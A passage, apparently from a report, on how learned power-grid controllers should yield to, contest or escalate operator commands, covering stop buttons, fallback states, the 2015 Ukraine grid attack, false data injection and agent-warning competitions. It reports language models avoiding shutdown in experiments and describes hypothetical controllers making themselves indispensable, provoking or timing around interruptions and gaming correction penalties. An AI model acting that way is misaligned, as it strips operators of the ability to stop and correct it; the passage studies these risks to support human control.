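Escalating can do slightly better. Suppose a second person reviews the command and independently catches 80% of the harmful ones that the operator missed. Together they catch 96%, but they drop nearly 10% of the sound ones. If the delay adds a loss of 6, the total loss is 15.6, against 16 for refusing. If the true *p* is 5%, the loss is 9.9 for escalating and 19 for refusing. The advantage disappears if the second person trusts the operator's judgment, so the reviewer should look at the reason for the command before seeing the operator's answer.

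Disabling protection is sometimes urgent. If a faulty scheme is about to cut off half a city, *B* is very large, and a locked control could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The company should give operators a quick, recorded way to disable such a scheme without going through the controller.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar approach to actions proposed by AI agents. It recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine when a person must decide, and relaxing approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable. By that standard, adjusting a transformer by one step needs less supervision than cutting off a town's power.

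*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models when an AI should ask a person about its own plans. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or checks. In one simulation, the AI had to cross an area with patches of lava that had not been there during its training. The person did not know the AI's destination and could only replace a bad move with a random safe one. The AI still learned to ask near the lava and move freely elsewhere, and it never entered the lava. In this model, though, the person can intervene only if the AI asks. That condition would be unacceptable in a control room, where the operator must also be able to stop a controller that wrongly classifies a situation as safe.

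### Stopping is different

The controller should obey a stop command without first weighing the costs and benefits. Operators may need to stop it because its calculations are wrong, and a stop that depended on those calculations could then fail.

In Carey's numerical example, a robot has a 10% chance of carrying a programming error that reverses part of its goal. In half of those cases, the error leads it to ignore a stop command and cause a loss of 50. This takes 2.5 off the average result, and the robot can never gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. If the designers hard-code the stop, the person can use it to raise the average to 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate stop module that engineers can verify even if the rest of the software contains errors. The remedy fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the stop works. On a grid,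 the stop should cut the controller's access to the switches, whatever the controller is doing.

A controller should not provoke a stop either. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) includes the conditions that an agent should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Suppose a controller loses points for every overload, but only while it is switched on. It could learn to behave oddly whenever the grid is in trouble, so that operators switch it off and further overloads don't count against it.

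Agents built on language models are another reason to keep the stop control outside the learned software. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and then learned that their next request would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, including the now outdated GPT-5, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A different team found that three models stopped avoiding shutdown when told exactly how to shut down. Thorstad reasonably sees these results as weak evidence that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, since the models may only have been trying to finish their task. But an operator with an overloaded line cannot wait for a model to resolve conflicting instructions.

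### What happens to the grid after a stop

The grid keeps running after a controller is switched off. Fabrizio et al. (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, note that the simulator they used automatically disconnects an overloaded line. If a controller stops halfway through relieving an overload, protection may therefore disconnect the line and cause a blackout.

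The effect of stopping a learned controller depends on when the operator does it. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, the learned program acts on the simulated grid only when lines approach their limits. Stopping such a program on a quiet night would change nothing, but stopping it during a heatwave could leave the operator with several urgent problems at once.

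*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets three conditions for a system that people can safely shut down. It must obey the shutdown command, people must be able to request a shutdown when they need one, and shutting down must not itself cause harm. Without the last condition, a system could obey any shutdown command and still avoid receiving one by making itself indispensable. This could happen unintentionally. A grid controller trained to save money, for example, might run lines so close to their limits that only its constant adjustments kept them safe. Operators could still shut it down, but doing so would make the lines unsafe.

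The company therefore needs a fallback state for everything the controller does, which is the condition that the equipment will settle into after a stop. Engineers might choose the following:

| What the controller was doing | Fallback after a stop |
|---|---|
| Adjusting a transformer in steps | Stay at the present step, then return to the transformer's ordinary automatic control |
| Changing a substation's layout | Hold the present layout if it is secure, otherwise follow a switching sequence that engineers have checked |
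| Adjusting many generators | Hold the last settings briefly, then switch to a fixed formula |
| Allowing a temporary overload with a remedy ready | Give the operator the remedy and the deadline, and arm an automatic scheme if the deadline is short |

Simple, fixed automation should carry out these steps, so that the learned software has no control once the operator presses the button. The fallback should also take effect if the controller crashes, since a crash also leaves the grid without it.

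A controller could check for a fallback before every action. For example, it might simulate the next 15 minutes as if it stopped right after the action, and reject any plan that would break a limit before an operator could reasonably take over. For layout changes, it would have to check each intermediate step as well as the final layout. This would rule out some cheaper plans that rely on frequent corrections, but it would let operators use the stop button at any time.

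Even with a fallback, the operator needs to know what the controller has left unfinished. The handover should list overloads with their deadlines, orders power plants have not yet completed, and schemes the controller has armed. An operator who takes over a grid within its limits could be surprised ten minutes later by a plant that is still cutting its output.

### Should the controller ever refuse?

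The policy above never lets the learned controller refuse a confirmed command on its own judgement. The main argument is that refusal makes sense only if the controller's estimate of harm remains high after a competent person has seen the objection and disagreed. In rare states, a high estimate may just mean that the controller has never encountered anything similar. The operator also has the authority to decide and will have to explain the decision afterwards.

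A refusal that the operator cannot bypass would also weaken human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

There are also serious reasons to allow refusal. If the controller is 90% sure that a command is harmful and that figure is accurate, the expected loss in the original example is 90 for yielding, 21.1 for contesting and 2 for refusing. A tired operator might confirm an order to energize a line while a crew is working on it. A controller that can contest but not refuse would then energize the line, despite having evidence that this would endanger the crew.

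A separate protection system can prevent that death. Engineers can design it to block any command to energize a line until the crew removes its safety lock. This is still a refusal, but it comes from a fixed rule rather than the learned controller.

Fixed rules will miss some harmful commands. If the controller is not allowed to refuse them, it will carry out a few after the operator dismisses a correct warning. If it is allowed to refuse, it will block some sound commands in emergencies that its designers did not foresee. The choice between these errors depends on whether the controller is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, even in conditions it has rarely or never encountered. Until a company has good evidence of that, the controller should contest commands that the rules allow but it judges harmful, and then obey the operator's decision.

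## What if the command comes from an intruder or rests on false data?

A controller that obeys every command from the operator's console will also obey an intruder who gains access to it. Having the controller object to harmful commands offers little protection, because the intruder can confirm them anyway. A genuine operator can also give a harmful order in good faith if someone has falsified the measurements. Checking identities helps against impostors but doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

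### Ukraine, December 23, 2015

Intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine that afternoon. The official US account, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), relies on interviews with staff because the investigators could not review the technical evidence. The three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. Several people opened breakers remotely, using remote access tools or the control software, and the companies believe the intruders had obtained legitimate login details beforehand. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

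*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, adds that one company lost 30 substations for three hours. The intruders caused the outages by operating the control systems themselves. Malicious software on the companies' computers only helped them get in and delayed the recovery.

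The intruders also erased computers and disabled communication equipment at substations. In one case they flooded a company's call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report outages. Those reports would have been one of the few sources of information that did not depend on the control system.

Staff switched to manual operation. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, notes that restoring the substations took manual work on site. Power was back within hours, but the companies were still operating under constraints two months later. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

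A learned controller might not have changed much. The intruders could have bypassed one that ran alongside the ordinary control software. Even if every switching command had passed through the controller, the intruders' commands would have come from valid accounts, and a controller that always yields to confirmed commands would have opened the breakers.

In August 2026, US agencies warned of an "active threat" to industrial controllers from people using AI-generated scripts, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026).

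### Checking who gave the order

An intruder may be able to operate breakers without an operator's account. Suppose an outage planner can request maintenance but cannot operate breakers, while the controller can operate every breaker in the region. If the controller acts on any request it receives, someone with the planner's password can black out a town. Security specialists call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with US, Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies, warns that the logs would look legitimate because a trusted program carried out the action.

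The controller should check that the person who gives each command is authorized to give it, since a permission checked only at login may be out of date an hour later. ASD's ACSC also recommends cryptographic signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A signature would stop an intruder who sends messages over the network without the key, but not one who has taken over the operator's computer and the key stored on it.

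For commands that could do serious harm, the company can require confirmation through a second channel that an intruder would have to break into separately. For example, an order to open breakers at five substations could appear at another desk, where a second operator approves it with a physical card. Alternatively, someone could call the operator who appears to have given the order. Calling a known number is safer than accepting an incoming call, because the caller could be the intruder. Repeating a spoken order back for confirmation would not be enough, because an impostor could confirm it too.

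The second channel has to be independent in practice. If both desks use the same login server, an intruder who controls that server may be able to approve their own commands. CISA similarly advises companies not to combine two login credentials that are easy to steal in the same way, such as a password and a certificate stored as a file.

A cheaper measure is to copy the controller's objections to a second screen that a colleague can see. An intruder could still confirm the command, but the colleague might notice that the operator who supposedly confirmed it is on a break.

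### How false measurements can pass the usual test

The state estimator has a built-in test for bad data. After finding the state that best fits the readings, it calculates what each meter should have shown in that state. The difference between the actual and calculated readings is the residual. In a simplified linear model, the program reports bad data when:

‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ > τ

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x̂* is the estimated state, and *H* converts that state into the readings it should produce. The double bars combine the differences between the actual and expected readings into one number. Even good meters are slightly inaccurate, so engineers choose the threshold τ to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate.

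Suppose 500 MW flows into a substation on one line and leaves on two others, 300 MW on one and 200 MW on the other. If a broken meter shows 400 instead of 300, more power seems to leave than arrives, and the residual is large. But if the two outgoing meters show 400 and 100, the total is still 500. If the related readings elsewhere on the grid also match, the test detects no error.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found that coordinated false readings can introduce errors of any size into parts of the estimate without failing the test. In their simulation of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to alter only ten to falsify one chosen quantity. They also stressed that this would be difficult in practice, because the attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance,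 and alter readings from protected sites. Experienced operators might also notice something wrong.

Later work suggests that keeping the grid's layout secret is a weaker defence than it seemed. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that the test has the same weakness in the full alternating-current model, and that an attacker can exploit it without detailed knowledge of the grid model. They conclude that grids need defences beyond checking whether measurements are consistent with each other. Both papers used simulated grids, and the intruders in Ukraine caused their blackout by simpler means. Even so, a deference policy cannot treat a clean residual test as proof that the data are true.

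### When agreement proves little

Suppose false readings put a line at 115% of its limit when it is really at 60%. The controller recommends opening the line, the contingency program flags no problem, and the operator agrees. All three relied on the same state estimate, so their agreement is closer to one independent check than three. Opening the line could actually overload neighbouring lines.

If there is a 1% chance that the readings are false, and the operator and controller would agree whether or not they are, their agreement leaves that chance at 1%. The operator could also phone the substation and have someone check the local instruments. If that check would expose a false reading nine times out of ten, and the reading passes, the chance that it is false falls to about 0.1%.

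A check is useful if its data reach the control room by a different route from the information being checked. The company at the other end of a shared line may have its own meter and communication links. A crew on site can see whether a breaker is open. Frequency is especially hard to falsify everywhere at once, because it is nearly the same across a connected grid and anyone with a simple meter can measure it.

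CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensor readings, such as temperature and voltage, and against their own senses. Operators cannot do this for all of the 200 or so commands in a shift, but they could do it for actions that would be hard to reverse and for unusual actions prompted by a sudden change in the data.

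### What should change under suspicion

An intruder gains if the controller obeys every command, but also if it stops accepting commands from the real operators. Someone could deliberately enter wrong passwords and send a few strange commands until the controller locked the control room out, just as the grid ran into trouble. The intruders who attacked Ukraine's grid put considerable effort into delaying the recovery, and a controller that locked out the operators could have added to the delay.

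False alarms are also a problem because attacks are rare. A control room that receives 400 commands a day handles 146,000 a year. If a detector wrongly flags one command in a thousand, it will flag 146 genuine commands a year. If a real attack occurs once every ten years, a controller that refused flagged commands would block about 1,460 genuine commands for each attack. Asking for a second confirmation instead would mean about three extra calls a week, which most control rooms could probably manage.

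Suspicion should therefore reduce what the controller does on its own and what a single account can order through it. It should not take away the operators' power to stop the controller, or to reach the switches by another route. A company might set these rules for a suspected intrusion:

| Command | Response |
|---|---|
| Stop the controller | Obey at once and switch to the fallback |
| Move a transformer by one step | Carry it out within fixed limits |
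| Open breakers at several substations | Wait for a second person on a separate channel |
| Disable protection | Wait for a second person and a check on site |
| Cut demand while independent meters show a dangerously low frequency | Carry it out at once and alert a second person |

An intruder could misuse the stop command, but would gain little if simple automation then kept the grid stable. Requiring a second confirmation would be worse, because it could hinder operators trying to stop a controller that the intruder had already taken over.

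The last row covers emergencies such as the one in Texas, where operators had only minutes to cut demand. An independent frequency reading can support such an order faster than a phone call can. It would not help with an order to relieve an overloaded line, because the overload may have no visible effect on frequency. The controller would then need a local measurement or a second person, and the line could be lost while it waits for either. A company has to decide beforehand whether it would rather risk losing the line or acting on a false order.

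People should decide when these rules apply. ASD's ACSC recommends that designers or operators, not the AI, determine when an action needs human approval. A shift supervisor could declare a suspected intrusion by phone, using criteria the company has written in advance. Ending the alert should also require a second channel, so that an intruder with an operator's account can't turn off the extra checks.

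### Limiting the size and speed of changes

Limits on switching can delay damage even if nobody suspects an attack. Suppose a company allows its control system to disconnect no more than three substations every ten minutes without a second approval. Disconnecting 30 would then take an hour and a half, long enough for staff to notice and intervene.

These limits have to apply wherever commands reach the equipment. If they existed only inside the learned controller, an intruder could avoid them by using the ordinary control software, which is what intruders used in Ukraine. Operators also need a quick way to lift the limits with a second person's approval, because saving the grid sometimes requires disconnecting a large part of it at once.

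An intruder could still stay below the limit for hours while small changes add up, or choose the three substations whose loss would do the most damage. A contingency check on each command would catch some of these cases if its data were correct.

### Working without the controller

If staff can no longer trust the control system, they may have to disconnect it from other networks. In July 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026) published a guide with CISA and other partners on doing this in stages. In the guide's example, a fictional transmission company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, and then all links between the control system and its other networks. It then cuts the less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates the most vital systems completely. The guide advises companies to set the trigger for each stage in advance, test the whole plan and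 keep a paper copy.

Isolation would stop a learned controller that runs on a vendor's servers, so the company should move the controller to its fallback state before cutting the connection. Operators would also lose automatic readings from neighbouring companies, which are among the best checks on false data. They might not be able to get these readings by phone. TechInformed reports that CISA tells companies to plan for unreliable telecommunications and for intruders who already have some access to their control networks.

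The last resort is to send people to operate the equipment by hand. That worked in Ukraine within hours, but only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). A company that reduces its field staff because a controller has made switching easier would lose some of this protection.

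### What official guidance recommends

The most relevant guidance is a set of voluntary principles that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They add that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. They also advise companies to set safe operating bounds, keep the ability to disable AI features, and ensure that any process using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual operation.

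The May 2026 guidance on AI agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter, but it mainly concerns language-model agents in office and business systems. It recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting such an agent switch a transmission grid. A narrow controller trained on a grid simulator is a different kind of program, but the advice on permissions and signed commands suits it equally well.

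ASD's ACSC also recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. On a grid, stopping is safe only if a fallback takes over, and an intruder who can create uncertainty can make the controller stop. Escalating doesn't help if the message goes to a console the intruder controls, so the controller needs a second place to send it.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies, including CISA, issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting. The practices are not specific to industrial control, so a grid company would still have to write its own rule for an urgent order from a console it no longer trusts.

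## How could a controller be trained to yield, contest and escalate?

A company can enforce parts of a deference policy with fixed software, such as a stop button that cuts the controller's access to the switches. Other parts need judgement, such as predicting which problems the controller cannot solve or deciding which commands it should object to. Training might supply that judgement. Most work on grids so far concerns escalation by controllers that warn when they predict they will fail, and much less concerns how a controller should treat an operator's command.

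### The 2021 competition on trust

Since 2019, RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Teams submit programs, known as agents, that must keep a simulated grid running. The agents improved over the first few competitions, but Marot (2022) of RTE explained in a presentation that they were still too far from perfect for operators to trust them to act alone. The 2021 competition therefore also scored agents on whether they warned of their own failures. Its agents are now out of date, but its scoring rules remain a useful example of how to express an operator's limited attention in numbers.

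*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the set-up, which used about a third of a standard 118-substation test grid. Each of the 24 test scenarios lasted a simulated week. Agents could act every five minutes, choosing from more than 70,000 switching actions as well as changes to generation. About once a day, at random times, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, usually favouring heavily loaded ones. A scenario ended in failure as soon as any customers lost power.

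An agent could raise an alarm and name the area of the grid where it expected trouble, out of three. To prevent constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget. An alarm cost 1, and an agent with less than 1 left could not raise one. The budget recovered by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3:

budget after an alarm = budget − 1

budget after five minutes without an alarm = budget + 1.5 ÷ 288

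An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours for the next. This is far stricter than the limit of several alarms an hour that process plants use. But an alarm in the competition meant more work for the operator, who was supposed to study the grid and make a difficult decision.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because the operator would have time for a proper study and the warning would still point to a specific problem. The agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm and gained up to 100 for a blackout with one, depending on the alarm's timing and the area it named. It gained the full 100 for a scenario without a blackout, however many alarms it had raised. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid made up 70%, as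 RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* confirms.

The paper gives this formula for a valid alarm:

score = 100 × (1 − *e* ÷ 25) × area factor

Here *e* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the ideal time. The area factor is 1 for the right area and about two thirds otherwise. The paper's results fit a version of this formula that squares *e* ÷ 25, but not the formula itself. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, which defines a closely related score for training agents, also squares the error. The table compares the two versions for alarms that received the lower area factor.

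| Alarm before the blackout | Score from the printed formula | Score with a squared error | Score in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| 40 minutes | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 35 minutes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 20 minutes | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 15 minutes | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |

The squared version penalizes small timing errors less. This wouldn't change who won, but anyone who trains a new agent on the printed formula will be preparing it for a different test.

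### How well the agents warned

The two best agents kept the grid running equally often, and the winner used fewer alarms.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time without enough budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The winning agent used a neural network to predict how switching actions would change line loads. It searched for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the most promising ones, and raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve an overload. The second agent looked only one action ahead and raised alarms mostly by rule, when lines were overloaded or out of service. It also used a learned model to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate.

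In one scenario, the second agent used up its budget early. Its last alarm came 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, so it received the full penalty. The winner survived that moment with four switching actions and failed much later in the week, when it still had enough budget to give a valid warning. Marot and colleagues suspect that the agents would have raised more alarms with a larger budget, so some of the well-timed alarms in other scenarios may have been luck.

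The agents were poor at locating the problem. Only one of their nine valid alarms earned the full area factor, which RTE's code also withholds when an alarm names more than one area. Some of the other eight may therefore have been vague rather than wrong, but an operator would still have had to search for the problem.

Seven failures incurred the penalty. In six of them the agent raised an alarm, but only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. The organisers considered that too late for an operator to study the problem. Their judgement may be too strict for a familiar problem with a remedy ready, like the one ERCOT's operators faced in 2021, but an agent that can't find a solution is more likely to hand over an unfamiliar problem.

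Marot and colleagues then tested whether simple rules could produce better alarms. Their first rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They added it to a passive agent, which never acted, and to an active one, which simulated many possible actions and chose the best. Across 24 scenarios, each a month long, the passive agent gave 14 valid alarms and the active one 10. The researchers then added an N-1 simulation, which raised an alarm if losing one of the lines the opponent could attack would cause a serious overload. The passive agent's total rose to 21 and the active agent's only to 13.

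The passive agent's failures were easy to predict because nobody would fix the overload. The active agent could fix many overloads, so an alarm for each one wasted its budget, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes. A controller that solves more problems by itself would have the same difficulty, because its warnings need to depend on the problems it cannot solve, and a standard contingency check does not identify those.

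The competition tested whether an agent could predict its own failures, which escalation requires. It did not test whether an operator could have used the warning, because no human took part and the simulation continued unchanged after an alarm. Agents also received no commands, so they had no opportunity to yield or contest.

### Later competitions and benchmarks

The next competition, described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), was set on a grid for 2050 with a much larger share of renewable energy and little fossil fuel. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the teams in second and third place used no learning. The second-place team had tried reinforcement learning, but found it did no better than searching a list of good actions. A company could therefore use conventional software to choose actions and reserve learning for the warnings.

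Warnings returned in 2023, in a competition that RTE ran with the Paris region on the full grid of 118 substations. Agents had to give an alert before a line failed if they expected that they could not cope with its loss during the following hour. This is closer to what N-1 security requires than the 2021 rule, because a warning after the failure no longer counted. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default scores for each line failure:

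| | Blackout within an hour | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert beforehand | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

Let *p* be the chance that losing the line would lead to a blackout. On average, an alert scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) and silence scores −10*p* + (1 − *p*). These scores are equal when *p* is one in seven, or about 14%, so an agent trained on them should learn to give an alert above that value. If operators complained about too many alerts, the designers could raise the threshold to one in three by increasing the penalty for a false alert from 1 to 5.

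The default scores also give an agent more for a blackout it predicted than for correctly staying silent and surviving, a mistake that a designer could easily overlook. A blackout ends the scenario and any chance of later points, and the full competition also scored how well the agent ran the grid, so causing blackouts would probably not have raised its total score. But a controller trained on the alert score alone might learn to fail after an alert, especially near the end of a scenario. Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate failures in the 2021 results and found none, but under that year's rules a predicted blackout could never earn more than avoiding one.

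The consultancy Artelys reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its agent won the 2023 competition with 64.96 points, against 64.11 for the runner-up. The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid and wasted less renewable energy, but Artelys scored 61 for its alerts and the runner-up 49. This is Artelys' own account, and van der Sar and colleagues list its agent as second, though they seem to have combined this competition with another held at TU Delft that year.

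Artelys also moved its agent to a more realistic simulator. The agent's score fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then recovered to 63.3 after some retraining. The scores did not count the alerts, so it is unclear whether the agent could still predict its own failures on an unfamiliar simulator. That ability could decline much more than an agent's skill at running the grid.

More recent benchmarks have focused on other difficulties. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides a grid among several agents, each responsible for its own substations, and finds that current methods struggle. For switching tasks, the training score combines keeping the grid running, avoiding overloads and limiting costs. The paper compares five benchmarks by size, number of agents, kinds of action and safety constraints, but not by whether an agent can receive an order or warn a person. Its division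 into areas could help train a controller to escalate problems that cross a boundary, if someone added an operator for each area.

### Learning when a person would do better

The alarms in these competitions depended only on the agent's chance of failing. Whether to hand over a problem should also depend on the operator's chance of solving it. Machine learning researchers call this approach learning to defer, a name that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced in *Predict Responsibly*. The model learns from examples that include both the right answer and what a human expert decided. In its simplest form, it should pass on a case when:

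chance that the person is right − cost of asking > chance that the model is right

Suppose asking an operator is as bad as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. The table compares this rule with a simpler one, under which the controller asks whenever it is less than 80% sure. The percentages are invented.

| Problem | Controller right | Operator right | Learning to defer | Simple threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
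| Routine overload | 95% | 97% | Act | Act |
| Overload near a repair crew | 90% | 99% | Ask | Act |
| Unfamiliar fault during an alarm flood | 60% | 50% | Act | Ask |

Learning to defer does better than a threshold on the controller's confidence when the controller is fairly confident but the operator can phone the crew and is almost certain to be right. The threshold doesn't take into account how likely the operator is to be right.

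In the third case, under the rule, the controller acts alone because the operator is overwhelmed, even though the controller is little better than a coin toss. That might slightly reduce mistakes on average, but it would take authority away from operators in the emergencies where they are most accountable for the result. It would also rely on estimates for conditions that the training data hardly cover. A company should therefore decide in advance which actions always need approval and use learning to defer only for the rest.

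To learn how well operators handle a kind of problem, the model also needs many examples of their decisions on it, which grid companies rarely have. If a controller has dealt with routine overloads by itself for years, the company has no recent operator decisions to compare with the controller's, and old records may overstate the skill of operators who have since lost practice. Simulator sessions could supply new examples if operators regularly use them to solve the problems the controller normally handles.

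The severity of mistakes matters as well as their frequency. A controller and an operator might each be right 95% of the time, but one's errors might be harmless while the other's cause blackouts. A company can replace the chances in the rule with expected losses, using the same values as for contesting a command. The attention budget could then set the penalty for asking, which would be low on a quiet night and rise with each recent interruption. The budget should not be an absolute limit, because a controller that had used it up on minor problems could not report a serious one.

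### Training that includes interruptions

Operators will sometimes stop a controller while it is learning or producing data for its next round of training. With some learning methods, the controller learns to avoid these interruptions. This problem differs from the off-switch game, which models whether a machine has a reason to accept being stopped, because here training may give the controller a reason to prevent it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to remove that reason. They found that Q-learning, a common method, already avoids creating it and that Sarsa, another method, needs a small change to do the same.

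Both methods estimate how valuable each action is by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of what will follow. They differ in that estimate:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards and is 1 in this example. Suppose a controller can relieve an overload by changing a substation's layout in two steps. Completing both steps is worth 10, but if an operator stops the controller after the first, the result is worth only 2. The controller could instead pay a power plant to reduce output, which is worth 7 and which operators never interrupt. During training, operators stop half of the layout changes.

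Sarsa values the layout change at ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, so the controller learns to pay the power plant. Q-learning calculates the value as if the best next action will follow, which gives 10, so the controller keeps changing the layout. Now suppose operators are busy during a shift handover and stop only 10% of layout changes. Sarsa would value the change at 9.2 during the handover and 6 at other times. The controller could learn to wait for the handover, when operators are least likely to stop it, even though it had learned nothing about operators except how often they intervened.

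Q-learning will also learn to avoid interruptions unless the training data record them as changes to the controller's own action, rather than as grid events like a line failure. The controller must also be allowed to finish enough layout changes to learn their value. The mathematical results are only a guide, because they concern simple versions of these methods, while a grid controller uses a neural network to estimate values it has never observed.

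Several grid agents learn in a way closer to Sarsa. Artelys, for example, trained part of its agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO). As van der Sar and colleagues explain, such methods usually learn from the results of the agent's current behaviour. If those results include interruptions, the agent will tend to favour actions that operators do not interrupt.

When an operator interrupts a plan in a simulator, the software can copy the simulated grid at that moment, let the plan run to its end in the copy, and train the controller on that result. The controller then learns what the plan would have achieved, and being stopped neither raises nor lowers its score. Deleting interrupted attempts from the training data instead would make the plan look better than it is, because operators are more likely to stop a plan that is going badly.

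A controller trained this way may keep choosing plans that do harm if an operator stops them halfway. The fallback check can reject such plans before the controller starts them. Using a fixed check for this is safer than letting the controller learn which plans operators tend to interrupt.

### Learning from overrides

A controller should learn from some interruptions, such as when an operator replaces a bad switching action with a good one. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) used corrections of this kind to train a controller on a simulated distribution network with 13 nodes. The controller had to keep voltages within 5% of their normal value and limit energy losses by switching capacitor banks, which raise the voltage, and charging or discharging batteries.

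The "human guidance" in this study came from a program designed to imitate an operator's reasoning. The program simulated each action before it took effect. If any voltage would leave the permitted range, the program first tried switching a capacitor bank. If that was not enough, it adjusted the batteries' reactive power and then their active power, using estimates of how much each would change the voltage.

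The researchers kept both the rejected action and its replacement as training examples. They gave the rejected action a reward that was always lower than the replacement's by at least a fixed margin:

reward for rejected action ≤ reward for replacement − margin

The controller was also trained directly to imitate the replacement actions, with less emphasis on this as training went on. In effect, it could learn from each correction both that its action was bad and what to do instead. From an ordinary penalty, it could have learned only that the action was bad.

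The researchers then switched the guidance program off and tested the controller alone, on 50 simulated days of 24 decisions each.

| Training method | Voltage readings outside the limits | Largest deviation from normal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 7.5% |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard method | 0.49% | 5.8% |
| SAC with an adjustable penalty for violations | 0.41% | 6.1% |
| SAC with simpler rule-based corrections | 0.36% | 5.7% |
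| SAC with the penalty and paired corrections | 0% | 4.9% |

Testing without the guidance program was important because the program had replaced many of the unsafe actions during training before they could do harm. The results suggest that the controller had learned the corrections and no longer depended on the program. But the largest deviation was barely inside the 5% limit. Even if all 1,200 decisions were independent, seeing no violations would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about one decision in 400. The network was also very small compared with a transmission grid.

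A real operator's corrections would be much less consistent than the guidance program's. The program corrected only voltage problems, which the controller could also observe, and it checked every action. If an operator overrode a good action because of a phone call, the controller might learn to avoid that action whenever the grid looked similar, and might then not propose it when the operator later wanted it.

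The absence of an override is even less informative. The operator in the earlier example approved 89 of 90 good recommendations and 8 of 10 bad ones. A controller that learned from those decisions would receive three corrections, one of them mistaken, and 97 approvals, eight of them for bad actions. It would learn that most of its existing mistakes were acceptable. Approvals should count as training examples only if other evidence supports them, such as a later simulation or a review by a second operator.

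Akter and Nazaripouya's scoring also includes a fixed penalty for each action that the program corrects. That was safe in their study because no bad action could escape the program's check. Human operators miss some mistakes, so a controller could reduce its penalty either by acting better or by acting when they were unlikely to notice. For example, if operators seldom looked at small changes, it might split one questionable change into five small ones. Training should therefore penalise an action for the harm it does rather than for being stopped.

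The training data also needs to record why an operator intervened. After the event, the software could offer the operator two choices, "wrong action" and "other reason". An override marked "wrong action" would create a paired example like those in the voltage study. One marked "other reason", or left unclassified, would be neutral, like the stop in the layout example. Operators will sometimes choose the wrong answer or skip the question, so engineers should review overrides that led to large changes before using them for training.

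### A training set of commands

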